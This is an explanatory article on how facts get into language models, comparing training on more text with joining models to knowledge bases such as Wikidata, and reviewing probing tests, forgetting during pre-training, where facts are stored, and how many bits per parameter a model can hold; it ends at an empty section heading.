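# Putting facts into language models: more training text or structured knowledge bases

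## What are the two ways of putting facts into a model?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the words of a text. Much of the text it learns from is about the world, so it learns facts along with grammar. For example, after "The capital of France is", a trained model puts most of the probability on "Paris". Developers can add more facts either by training the model on more text or by connecting it to a knowledge base (also called a knowledge graph), which is a structured collection of entities and the relations between them. An entity is a person, place, work or other thing with its own entry in the collection.

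The sentence "Bob Dylan wrote Blowin' in the Wind in 1962" can illustrate both ways of putting facts into a model. It is an example from *ERNIE* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2019), an early attempt to join a language model to a knowledge base.

### The fact as text

Before a model can process this sentence, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers (or vector) that the model has learned for that token. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a Google model of the same name with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. In the smaller version of the model, each embedding has 768 numbers, so the table of embeddings takes up about 23 million of the 110 million parameters. Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts in training, and they hold whatever it has learned.

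The vectors then pass through a Transformer, the type of network used in BERT and most later language models. It is a stack of layers, 12 in the smaller BERT and 24 in the larger one, which has 340 million parameters. In each layer, an operation called self-attention mixes some information from the other tokens into each token's vector, with weights that depend on the text. The token "wind" enters the stack with the same embedding in a weather report and in an article on Dylan, but leaves with a different vector in each case.

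Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, sets the parameters. In the most common form the model predicts each next word from the words before it. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, write the prediction as

p(next word | words so far) = softmax(W·h + b)

Here h is the vector the network has computed at that point in the text, and W and b are parameters that turn h into a score for each word in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

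BERT is trained differently. Its training program picks 15% of the tokens at random, and the model has to predict them from the words on both sides. The program replaces most of the chosen tokens with a blank marker. It leaves a tenth of the chosen tokens unchanged and replaces another tenth with random tokens, because the blank marker will not appear in the texts the model processes after training.

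Suppose the program blanks out "Dylan" in the example sentence. An untrained model gives "Dylan" no more probability than thousands of other tokens. The training procedure calculates how to change each parameter slightly to make "Dylan" more likely, then applies those changes. Nobody has to label the sentence as a fact. One such step has little effect, but BERT's training text contained 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia, and a well-known fact appears in such a corpus many times and in many wordings. Each appearance is called an exposure. With enough exposures, the model will fill the blank correctly without consulting an outside source. The fact is then parametric knowledge, which isn't held in any single parameter. Developers who want to add facts later can run the same procedure on new text, which is called continued pre-training.

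### The fact as an entry

A knowledge base stores the same information as a fact triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Blowin' in the Wind, composer, Bob Dylan). *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (Safavi and Koutra, 2021) defines a knowledge base as having a set of entities E, a set of relation types R, and triples (s, r, o) in which s and o belong to E and r belongs to R. A schema, usually designed by human engineers, fixes which types of entity and relation may occur. Some knowledge bases attach more detail to a triple. *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of how knowledge bases are built, gives the example of Dylan's marriage to Sara Lownds, with the years 1965 to 1977 attached.

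The best-known open knowledge base is Wikidata, which volunteers edit and the Wikimedia Foundation hosts. It started in 2012 and now has over 120 million items, according to Wikimedia Deutschland's *Wikidata & Wikibase*. Each item has an identifier that does not depend on any name or language. Dylan is Q392 and the song is Q640529, and other databases can link to the same identifiers. Carnegie Hall in New York does this in its public performance data. The Carnegie Hall Data Lab's *Blowin' in the Wind* entry names Dylan as creator and gives 1963 as the date of creation, a year later than the sentence from *ERNIE*. Like any reference work, a knowledge base can be wrong or disagree with other sources, but the disputed date is in one identifiable field, where an editor can change it. In a training corpus, both years may appear in any number of documents.

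To use the entry together with running text, software has to establish that the words "Bob Dylan" refer to Q392. This step, called entity linking, is harder than looking up a string because names are ambiguous. Yasunaga and Leszczynski's Stanford lecture, *Integrating Knowledge in Language Models*, gives the example "Washington was the first president of the United States", where the linker must choose the man (Q23) over the state (Q1223). Verbs can be ambiguous too. Dylan "wrote" both a song and the memoir *Chronicles: Volume One*, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the two statements have the same pattern for a model unfamiliar with the titles, something like "unknown wrote unknown". The knowledge base records the song and the book as different types of thing, and links Dylan to the song as "composer" and to the book as "author".

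### How the question arose

Two papers in 2019 took opposite approaches. In May, Zhang and colleagues published *ERNIE*, which feeds Wikidata entities into BERT. They argued that models trained on text alone make too little use of structured knowledge. In September, Petroni and colleagues tested how much of a knowledge base BERT already contained without added entities.

Their test, LAMA (short for "language model analysis"), turns facts into fill-in-the-blank statements. They wrote one template by hand for each relation, such as "[subject] was born in [blank]" for birthplaces. The model ranks a shared vocabulary of about 21,000 tokens to fill the blank. They count a fact as known if the right token comes first, and the score is the percentage of facts known, averaged over relations. The facts come from four sources: Google-RE, a set of birth and death facts from Wikipedia; T-REx, a sample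 of Wikidata triples; ConceptNet, a collection of common-sense relations; and 305 questions from the reading test SQuAD. The test includes only single-token answers, which excludes most book titles and many personal names, such as "Bob Dylan".

A relation extractor, a program that reads sentences and outputs triples, built the knowledge base used for comparison. It received sentences known to express the test facts. It also got generous help with entity linking, so it could score even if it had attached the right kind of relation to the wrong subject. For each relation, a simpler baseline always gave the answers that were most frequent in the test.

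| Test facts | Number of facts | Most frequent answers | Extracted knowledge base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 5,527 | 4.4 | 7.6 | 10.5 |
| T-REx, one-to-one relations | 937 | 1.8 | 10.0 | 74.5 |
| T-REx, many-to-one relations | 20,006 | 23.9 | 33.8 | 34.2 |
| T-REx, many-to-many relations | 13,096 | 22.0 | 36.7 | 24.3 |
| T-REx, all | 34,039 | 22.0 | 33.8 | 32.3 |

BERT-large did almost as well as the extracted knowledge base on Wikidata facts and better on Google-RE. Petroni and colleagues concluded that language models trained on ever larger corpora might one day replace knowledge bases extracted from text.

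The comparison is narrower than the title of their paper suggests. It tested the model against facts extracted automatically from sentences. It could not include curated Wikidata, which supplied the right answers for T-REx. The highest score, 74.5, comes from only two relations, including "capital of". On many-to-many relations, such as which countries maintain diplomatic relations with each other, BERT-large was only about two points better than the baseline that repeats the most frequent answers. Petroni and colleagues warned that the model may have learned which names tend to occur together without "understanding" the sentences.

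### Guessable answers

*E-BERT*, a later study by Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), shows how much a model can raise its LAMA score by guessing from names. It compares BERT to a quiz contestant who correctly says that the actor Jean Marais spoke French, and then says that Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, spoke Italian. The contestant gets half the points, perhaps without knowing anything about either man. In 12% of the LAMA facts the study examined, the answer is part of the subject's name, as in "Apple Watch" and Apple. Removing these questions lowered the smaller BERT's score from 29.2 to 22.3. Also removing people whose names give away their language or country lowered it to 20.2, roughly two thirds of the original score.

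The wording of the question and the spread of the answers also matter. In LAMA, the five most common answers to a relation cover 48% of its facts on average. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) built a second test from Wikidata with the same 41 relations, in which every answer occurs equally often. BERT-large's score dropped from 30.4 to 16.5. Some drop would be expected even from a model that never guesses, because an even spread gives obscure places as much weight as London, and models have learned less about them. But the model's answers hardly changed with the test. Its five most frequent answers still made up 52% of its output, although the five most common correct answers now covered only 8% of the facts. For more than half of the relations, its answers also correlated strongly with those it gave when the subject was blanked out. Cao and colleagues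 call this "guided guessing", meaning that the template suggests a set of likely answers and the subject only slightly influences the choice among them.

LAMA may also understate what a model knows, because a model can hold a fact and still miss it when the template is unlike anything in its training text. Petroni and colleagues therefore regarded LAMA scores as a lower bound. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) searched for better wordings and raised accuracy from 31.1% to 39.6%. Part of that gain is suspect, however. Cao and colleagues found that for the relation "work location", the template "x was born in y" scored 40.3 and "x used to work in y" only 11.0. The first template is a worse question, but it happens to prompt the test's most common answers. Since LAMA can either overstate or understate a model's knowledge, a score of 32 does not mean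 that the model knows 32% of the facts. Later work, beginning with Google's T5 model in 2020, mostly uses closed-book question answering, in which the model answers ordinary questions without documents or search.

### Four places where a knowledge base can enter

Training on text adds facts only through the corpus, while a developer can add a knowledge base in four places, which differ a good deal in the work they involve.

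Facts from a knowledge base can enter the network as vectors. An entity embedding is a vector that stands for Q392 whether the text says "Dylan", "Bob Dylan" or "the singer". *A Survey of Knowledge Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2021) describes TransE, a common method of computing such vectors, which places entities and relations in a shared space so that subject plus relation lands near object. The vector for the song plus the vector for "composer" should be near the vector for Dylan. The network then combines these vectors with the vectors for ordinary tokens. Someone first has to link mentions in the text to entities in the knowledge base, and if the knowledge base changes, both the entity embeddings and the model may need retraining.

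A second option is to leave the network as it is and change the training task. The developer might replace "Bob Dylan" in the sentence with "Joni Mitchell" and train the model to detect the swap. The knowledge base supplies a replacement of the same type, in this case another songwriter, so that the model can't detect the swap from grammar alone. After training, the model runs without the knowledge base.

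The third place is the training text itself. Verbalisation turns triples into ordinary sentences, such as "Blowin' in the Wind is a song by Bob Dylan", and the model is trained on them like any other text. The two ways of adding facts are then largely the same, except that verbalisation lets the developer choose which facts the corpus contains and how often each appears.

Finally, the triples can stay outside the parameters, in an external fact store that the model queries while it writes. According to Yasunaga and Leszczynski, edits to the store take effect without retraining, and users can see which fact an answer is based on. But the system is more complex and needs more memory.

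### What to compare

Accuracy is the obvious criterion. In *Large Language Models, Knowledge Graphs and Search Engines* (January 2025), Hogan, Dong and colleagues asked three language models which Turing Award winners were born in Latin America. The correct answer is Manuel Blum. One model added a man who never won the award, another added a winner born in Italy, and the third found nobody. Newer models may well get this question right, but a language model can still produce a statement that no source supports, whereas a wrong answer from a knowledge base usually comes from a wrong or missing entry.

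Average scores hide how well a method handles rare facts, so coverage of rare facts has to be considered separately. Text covers far more of the world than any knowledge base, but a model may not retain a fact that appears only a few times in its training text. A knowledge base stores a triple about a little-known village as reliably as one about Paris, provided someone has entered it.

The two methods need different resources to scale. Training on more text takes more computing and, at some point, more parameters. Researchers measure how efficiently a model uses its parameters in bits per parameter, the amount of factual information it stores divided by its number of parameters. Unlike text, a curated knowledge base needs annotators and a schema. Most ways of joining a knowledge base to a model also need an entity linker that works on the texts in question.

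A knowledge base is easier to update than a model. Anyone with editing rights can correct Dylan's entry in a minute. To correct a model, developers can retrain it, continue its pre-training on new text, or try knowledge editing, which directly changes chosen parameters so that the model outputs a different fact. Hogan and colleagues saw no principled way to guarantee that such an edit has the intended effect. They note that even removing the offending text and retraining from scratch may not help, because a model can produce a wrong answer by blending several correct passages.

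## How does a model learn a fact from plain text?

Training on a sentence that states a fact changes a model's parameters only slightly. Training on later text undoes part of that change, so the model retains the fact only if other sentences repeat it before the change disappears.

### From a sentence to a change in the parameters

Suppose a model in training has processed "Blowin' in the Wind is a song by Bob" and gives "Dylan" a probability of 2% and "Marley" 10%. The next word in the text is "Dylan". The training program expresses the error as a number, the loss:

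loss = −log p(Dylan | words so far)

The loss is zero when the model gives the right word a probability of one, and it grows as that probability falls. Training reduces the loss by changing the scores that go into the softmax. It pushes the right word's score up in proportion to one minus its probability, and pushes every other word's score down in proportion to that word's probability. Here "Dylan" gets an upward push of 0.98 and "Marley" a downward push of 0.10. If the model had already given "Dylan" a probability of 95%, the upward push would be only 0.05. A sentence therefore changes the model most when the model predicts it badly.

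The program then changes each parameter according to how strongly it affects the loss:

new value = old value − learning rate × slope of the loss

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step. Developers usually lower it as training goes on.

OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, processes about 4 million tokens per step in pre-training, so one sentence about a Dylan song contributes very little to a step. The same parameters also help to predict words about cooking and football. Later steps adjust them for those texts, which can make the model forget what it learned about Dylan.

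Repetition counters forgetting, but repeating an identical sentence mostly trains the model to complete that sentence. A rewording such as "Dylan composed Blowin' in the Wind" shares little with the original except the fact, so a model trained on both is more likely to connect Dylan with the song in a way that works for other wordings too. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this with invented biographies. Their models could reliably answer questions about a fact only if the training text had presented it in varied forms.

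### What one exposure does

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured how a model learns individual facts. To ensure the facts were new to the model, they had GPT-4 write 120 Wikipedia-style passages about invented things, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They then resumed OLMo's pre-training from saved checkpoints, with its original data, and inserted the passages into the batches. Forty passages appeared once, forty appeared ten times in identical form, 100 steps apart, and forty appeared ten times with new wording each time. Training then continued on ordinary text for 1,500 steps.

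Each passage came with 15 fill-in-the-blank tests. Five used a sentence from the passage, five used a reworded sentence, and five required the model to combine several sentences. After every training step, Chang and colleagues recorded the log probability the model assigned to the missing words.

Each exposure raised the log probability at once, and the gain then shrank until the next exposure. The rise was largest for exact sentences and smallest for the tests that combined several. To measure forgetting, the study calculates the share of the gain that remains t steps after its peak:

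R(t) = (ℓ(t) − ℓ₀) / (ℓ_peak − ℓ₀)

Here ℓ₀ is the log probability before the first exposure, ℓ_peak is the highest value shortly after the last exposure, and ℓ(t) is the value t steps later. Between two moments t₁ and t₂, R falls by about a·log(t₂/t₁), where a is the decay constant. Chang and colleagues call this a power law, although the formula they fit is logarithmic. For the 7-billion-parameter model in mid-training, a was about 0.25 for passages repeated word for word. Forgetting slowed over time, with the model losing roughly a quarter of its gain between steps 10 and 100 and another quarter between steps 100 and 1,000.

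Identical copies produced bigger rises than reworded ones, but those rises faded faster, and by the end of the measurements the two groups had gained about the same. The clearer benefit of rewording was that it almost closed the gap between tests with exact sentences and tests with reworded ones. The evidence that rewording slows forgetting is weaker. With rewording, the decay constant for exact sentences fell from 0.25 to 0.21 in the 7-billion-parameter model in mid-training, but rose from 0.24 to 0.26 in the 1-billion-parameter model at the same stage.

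The larger model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one. But when Chang and colleagues compared checkpoints that had processed about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, the later ones gained no more from an exposure than the earlier ones. This held even when they trained all three with one constant learning rate, so the lower learning rate late in training does not explain it.

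### Why more text still helps

Models trained on more text usually learn more facts, which is consistent with this result. The result concerns the gain from a single exposure, while how well a model learns a fact depends on the total gain from all its exposures. If a fact occurs once in every billion tokens, a model is exposed to it 170 times in 170 billion tokens and 1,500 times in 1.5 trillion. The additional exposures can improve learning even if the 1,500th helps no more than the 170th.

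The gains add up only if the exposures come close enough together. Chang and colleagues extrapolated their forgetting curves to estimate when the whole gain would be gone. For reworded sentences and the 7-billion-parameter model in mid-training, this took about 90 billion tokens. If a fact recurs less often than that, each gain vanishes before the next one arrives, and training for longer on the same mix of text won't help. They call this limit the learnability threshold, and suggest that larger and more varied corpora help because more facts recur often enough to be learned. With batches one sixteenth of the original size, the estimated threshold dropped to about 3 billion tokens.

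These thresholds are rough. The experiment followed forgetting over only about 6 billion tokens after the last insertion, so the 90 billion figure is a long extrapolation. Chang and colleagues also expect the real limit to differ between types of fact. They measured only probabilities and didn't check when a model would write the fact in an answer.

*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) gives an idea of how many times a model must see a fact before it can answer correctly. Researchers inserted invented facts into the pre-training data of models with 360 million parameters, then tested the models with multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose steeply over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. Larger models may need fewer exposures, since they gain more from each one.

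### Real facts in a real corpus

Real facts are harder to count than invented ones, because a text may call the same football team "the Buffalo Bills", "Buffalo" or "the team". In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by marking the entity mentions in English Wikipedia, a corpus of 3.6 billion tokens, before training models on it. They used Wikipedia's hyperlinks, an entity linker and a program that works out what pronouns and descriptions refer to. This produced 400 million mentions of more than 7 million entities, each tied to a Wikidata identifier.

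These marks let the researchers look up which entities appeared in the training text at each step, but the models never received them. The suite has 12 models, with 170 million, 600 million or 1 billion parameters, trained for one to six passes through the corpus. Gottesman and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, about 4,000 in all.

LMEnt tested its models on PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure entities, and counted how many training passages mentioned both a question's subject and its answer. This count predicted correct answers better than the number of passages about the subject alone or the page views of its Wikipedia article. The LMEnt models answered 66% of questions correctly when subject and answer often appeared together, but only 7.4% of all questions. OLMo-2-1B, whose corpus was about a thousand times larger, scored 74% on the first group and 13.9%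 overall. The LMEnt models all learned from the same text, and the larger ones did better on facts that appeared in at least 100 passages but little better on rarer ones.

Gottesman and colleagues also checked the 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps for answers that had become right or wrong. The model was more likely to learn frequent facts, but it also forgot more of them. It forgot 5.2% of facts with more than 1,000 passages in an interval and newly learned 8% of those with only 1 to 10. The last 20,000 steps added the most facts, although the learning rate was lowest then. Timing also varied by relation, and learning about countries peaked later than learning about religions.

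Some of these changes may be lucky guesses, as in the LAMA tests, because questions about religion or country have few plausible answers.

The way a text names entities may matter too. Among facts with more than 1,000 passages, those the model answered correctly had a larger share of passages that named both entities instead of using pronouns or descriptions. This is only a correlation, and Gottesman and colleagues suggest testing whether names help by substituting them for pronouns in the training text.

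Frequent facts are also harder to override. The researchers put a false statement such as "The capital of France is Rome" in the prompt and then had the model complete the same sentence. Models were less likely to repeat the false answer when the true answer and the subject had often appeared together in training. They were more likely to repeat it when their answers about the fact had switched between right and wrong during training.

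### Where the facts sit

Besides self-attention, each Transformer layer contains a feed-forward layer, which processes each token's vector separately. Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a typical Transformer's parameters, and their formula closely resembles a lookup memory:

FF(x) = f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + … + f(x·kₙ)vₙ

Here x is the token's vector. Each key k is a vector of parameters, and multiplying it by x measures how well the two match. The function f typically sets negative matches to zero. Each key is paired with a value v, another vector of parameters, which the layer adds to its output in proportion to the match. In principle, a key that matches text about 1960s protest songs could be paired with a value that makes "Dylan" more likely.

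In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) studied what such keys respond to. They sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model and showed graduate students the 25 training passages that best matched each key. The students found a pattern for every key. In the lower layers, a key's passages often just ended with the same word, such as "substitutes". In the upper layers, they more often shared a topic, such as television shows. The upper-layer values also carried some information about the next word. A value's top-ranked word matched the next word of the key's best passage in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% by chance.

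These are patterns in text, and few of them are facts. A layer's output also usually depends on many keys. A typical passage activates hundreds of keys in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word differed from the top word of every individual value.

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), a critique, traces the stronger claim to Dai and colleagues, who in 2022 coined the term "knowledge neuron" for a key-value pair that stores part of a fact. *Darkness Visible* (2026) repeats their method on 20 prompts and finds many of the same neurons each time, even for answers as unrelated as Paris and Jupiter. Switching off these neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points, though it should have fallen if they stored the facts. The paper concludes that the neurons direct information and that the facts arrive through attention.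 But the test covers few prompts and one layer, and switching off attention heads lowered the right answer's probability by only 1.4 points.

Other evidence still favours the feed-forward layers. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that when models were trained on invented biographies, learning stalled while the attention patterns needed for recall formed, and the models learned facts about individual people only afterwards. Further training on new people collapsed the models' knowledge of the earlier ones within a few hundred steps but hardly changed the attention patterns. A toy network with a feed-forward layer and no attention forgot in much the same way. This suggests that attention finds and moves the relevant information while the feed-forward layers store most of it, and that new key-value pairs can damage old ones.

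Finding which layer holds a given fact is harder. In a common method called causal tracing, researchers start with a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", which the model GPT-J completes with "Seattle" with a probability of 92%. They add random noise to the subject's embeddings, which lowers this to 0.1%. They then restore the original vectors in a few layers at a time and check which layers bring back the right answer.

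In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model. Many appeared to be stored outside layers 4 to 9, which editing methods usually change. Yet editing those layers worked just as well for these facts. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. A successful edit therefore does not show that the edited layer originally stored the fact.

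Researchers have not settled how precisely facts can be located within a model. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports feed-forward neurons in early layers that each respond to one particular entity. The evidence was clearest in Qwen2.5-7B and weaker in the six other models tested. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) describes the evidence that feed-forward layers store facts as strong, a common view that doesn't require each fact to have its own neuron.

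### Larger models and better blanks

In an early study of model size, *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) counted correct answers without examining where the models stored facts. They used Google's T5 models, which learn by filling in missing stretches of text. They trained these models further on question-answer pairs, then tested them closed-book on new questions. The questions in Natural Questions and WebQuestions come from web searches, and those in TriviaQA come from quiz leagues. The scores are percentages of answers that match the expected wording.

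| Model | Parameters | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 220 million | 25.9 | 27.9 | 29.1 |
| T5-Large | 770 million | 28.5 | 30.6 | 35.9 |
| T5-3B | 3 billion | 30.4 | 33.6 | 43.4 |
| T5-11B | 11 billion | 32.6 | 37.2 | 50.1 |
| T5-11B with salient span masking | 11 billion | 34.8 | 40.8 | 60.5 |

On TriviaQA, a model 50 times larger gave about 70% more correct answers. The scores understate what the models could do. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 answers to Natural Questions that the automatic test had marked wrong, and 38% were not clear errors. For example, some answers were correct but worded differently, and some questions had no single answer unless a date was given.

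Natural Questions is a poor measure of what a model learned in pre-training. In *Studying Strategically*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2020) trained a randomly initialized BART model on only the benchmark's question-and-answer pairs. It scored about 20%, and general pre-training added only four or five points.

The last row of the table shows the effect of salient span masking, a technique from Guu and colleagues. A program hides names and dates in Wikipedia sentences, and the model has to restore them. When the blanks are random, the model can often fill them using grammar alone, because the missing words are ones like "the" or "in". If the blank covers "1962" in a sentence about Dylan, the model can tell from grammar that a year is missing, but not which one. Roberts and colleagues gave T5-11B another 100,000 steps of this training, which raised its TriviaQA score from 50.1 to 60.5, a larger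 gain than from expanding the model from 3 billion to 11 billion parameters.

The extra training used Wikipedia, so part of the gain may have come from more factual text rather than the choice of blanks. Two later studies separated these effects in much smaller models. Ye and colleagues raised BART-base's score on TriviaQA from 21.8 to 22.9 with random blanks and to 23.6 with salient ones. In *The Effect of Masking Strategies on Knowledge Retention by Language Models*, Wallat, Zhang and Anand (2023) trained T5-small on 10,000 Wikipedia passages and asked it questions about them. Random blanks raised the score from 51.2 to 53.5, and salient blanks raised it to 56.1. In both studies, about half of the improvement with salient blanks came from the additional text.

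Wallat and colleagues also found that learning to answer questions erased some of what the model had just learned from the passages. Alternating between the two kinds of training, instead of finishing one before starting the other, raised scores by about a quarter.

Roberts and colleagues pointed out that training doesn't guarantee that a model will learn a particular fact. The loss measures how well the model predicts all the words in the corpus, and it can fall while the model's knowledge of facts gets worse. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) describes an experiment that trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the same documents 100 times, updating only a small set of added parameters. The model's predictions of the text improved and then levelled off, but its recall of facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed.

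Roberts and colleagues added that the model can't show where an answer came from and that developers have no explicit way to update or remove a fact. Researchers have since tried to provide one through knowledge editing.

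## How many facts fit into the parameters?

T5-11B answered about half of the TriviaQA questions correctly before its extra training on names and dates, but that score doesn't show how much its 11 billion parameters hold. Nobody knows how many facts its training text contained, how often each one appeared, or how many of the answers were guesses. To measure capacity, researchers train models on made-up, random facts. They know exactly how much information this text contains, and a model can do better than chance only by storing it.

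### Counting bits with invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li generated their biographies with a program. It draws each person's name from a pool of 160 million, then picks a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and gender at random. It uses sentence templates to write these up as a short paragraph, varying the wording and sentence order each time the person appears. The paragraph also names the city where the person works, but this adds no information because it follows from the employer.

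Choosing between two equally likely options takes one bit of information, and choosing among n options takes log₂ n bits. A birth city is one of 200, so it is worth 7.6 bits. There are also 67,200 possible birth dates, 300 universities, 100 subjects, 263 employers and 2 genders. Leaving out the name, a biography therefore contains

log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 × 2) ≈ 47.6 bits

The probabilities that a trained model gives to the right answers show how much of this it has stored. For a birth city, the calculation is

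bits stored = log₂ 200 + log₂ p(right city)

A model that has learned the list of 200 cities, but not who was born where, gives the right city a probability of 1/200 and scores zero bits. It scores 6.6 bits if it gives the right city a probability of one half, and the full 7.6 bits if that probability is 1. Allen-Zhu and Li add up the bits for all attributes and all people, add a smaller amount for the names, and divide by the number of parameters. They don't count stock phrases such as "received mentorship and guidance from", however well the model predicts them.

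### Two bits at 1,000 exposures, one at 100

Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on data about 10,000 to 10 million people. With 1,000 exposures to each person, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Models learned a dataset almost perfectly if it contained no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter. Whether a model was deep and narrow or shallow and wide made little difference.

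The models could also use most of what they had stored. After further training on questions about half of the people, they answered questions about the other half nearly as well as they completed the original sentences. Only models at the limit of their capacity did noticeably worse, by a factor of about 1.2. Models trained without varied wording stored almost as many bits but could answer almost no questions. A count of bits therefore gives only the maximum number of facts a model can state, and the model may be able to state far fewer.

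Models that Allen-Zhu and Li built without feed-forward layers still stored about 2 bits per parameter at 1,000 exposures, although at 100 exposures they stored less than two thirds as much as ordinary models. Attention layers can evidently hold facts too, but they need more repetition to learn them. More computation with the same parameters doesn't let a model store more facts. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), models that ran the same layers four times in a row stored about 2 bits per parameter, just like models that ran them once.

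### What the second bit costs

A model with 7 billion parameters, a common size for a small open model, could hold 14 billion bits at the higher rate. At 47.6 bits each, that is about 294 million biographies. The amount of training text depends on how long a biography is. Assuming 50 tokens:

| | 1,000 exposures | 100 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per parameter | 2 | 1 |
| Biographies stored | 294 million | 147 million |
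| Training text | 14.7 trillion tokens | 735 billion tokens |

With 100 exposures the model stores half as many facts from a twentieth of the text. Fifty tokens is a low estimate. The training lengths that Allen-Zhu and Li give for their larger datasets imply about 85 tokens per biography, which would raise the totals to 25 trillion and 1.25 trillion but leave the ratio unchanged. For comparison, Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens of all kinds, a figure that Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) cite in *How much do language models memorize?*

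A developer who wants all 294 million biographies could instead double the size of the model. At 1 bit per parameter, a model with 14 billion parameters would hold them after 100 exposures to each, which takes about 1.5 trillion tokens of training text. Training cost is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the larger model would cost about a fifth as much to train as the smaller one. It would cost more to run, which is one reason developers train small models for so long.

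### Lower precision and mixtures of experts

Developers often shrink a finished model by rounding its parameters from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit or 4-bit ones, a step called quantization. Allen-Zhu and Li found that their models lost almost no knowledge when rounded to 8 bits, so the rounded models stored 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, a quarter of the theoretical maximum of 8. Rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

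In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) confirmed for 4-bit numbers an earlier suspicion that a model would keep more knowledge if it used low precision during training. Their 25-million-parameter model stored about 1.7 bits of knowledge per parameter at full precision. Rounding it to 4 bits after training left less than 0.2, whereas a model trained with 4-bit numbers reached 1.0, or 1.2 with a better learning-rate schedule. Below 4 bits, none of the rounding methods they tried left any measurable knowledge.

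Paudel and Sheshappanavar also trained models whose parameters could take only three values. Under the usual schedule, the larger of these models gained capacity, then appeared to lose most of it late in training. Some of this loss may come from how bits are counted. Almost all the extra errors were about birth months, which the models had never learned, and very confident wrong answers reduce the total. The researchers leave open how much knowledge the models lost.

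A mixture-of-experts model also saves computation, by replacing each feed-forward layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and sending each token through only one or two of them. Allen-Zhu and Li tested models with 32 experts per layer, which used 8.8% of their parameters for any one token. For the same total number of parameters, ordinary models stored about 1.3 times as much at 1,000 exposures and 1.5 times as much at 100. The capacity of a mixture-of-experts model therefore depends mainly on its total size, even though it uses only a small part of its parameters for each token.

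### When facts are a small part of the text

All these figures come from training text that contains only useful biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained models on diluted text, in which seven eighths of the tokens described 100 million other people, most of whom appeared at most once. With 100 exposures to each useful biography, these models stored about a twentieth as much useful information as models trained on undiluted text. Even with 300 exposures, they stored a third of what models had stored from 100 exposures to undiluted text.

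Filler that repeated the biographies of only 1,000 people did no harm, presumably because the models soon learned them and had little more to store. Putting a special token at the start of every useful biography also reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that developers could mark real text in the same way by putting the name of the website, such as wikipedia.org, in front of each document.

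*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) used real web pages as the filler and found a sharper effect. A 70-million-parameter model was trained on a mix in which biographies of 320,000 people made up 20% of the tokens. At 2 bits per parameter, the model had enough capacity to store all the biographies, but after about 3,000 exposures to each person it still recalled almost nothing. Accuracy began to climb when biographies made up more than 30% of the mix. Larger models showed the same jump, and for a given mix, models below a certain size memorized almost none of the biographies.

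Their explanation is that training divides a limited capacity between the two kinds of text. Each bit of capacity goes where it reduces the overall loss most. A bit spent on a biography helps only when that person comes up, so its value depends on how often this happens. A bit spent on web text helps less and less as the model grows and has already learned the most useful patterns. Below a certain frequency, a fact loses this competition every time, however long training lasts. The frequency a fact needs is

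threshold frequency ∝ 1 / (model size)^(1+α)

where α describes how quickly the loss on web text falls with model size. Gu and colleagues measured an exponent of about 1.15, so doubling a model's size lowers the threshold by a little more than half. Chang and colleagues had explained their own learnability threshold by forgetting. The two explanations are compatible, and both imply that rare facts need larger models or more repetition.

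Based on this theory, Gu and colleagues removed half of a set of 1.28 million biographies so that the rest appeared twice as often, and the model's accuracy rose from near zero to 37%. In a test with real Wikipedia biographies, they added short entries that listed only name, birth date and occupation. These took up little space, so each fact could appear more often in the same amount of text. With enough of these entries, the model learned 20 times as many facts.

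### Why other estimates differ

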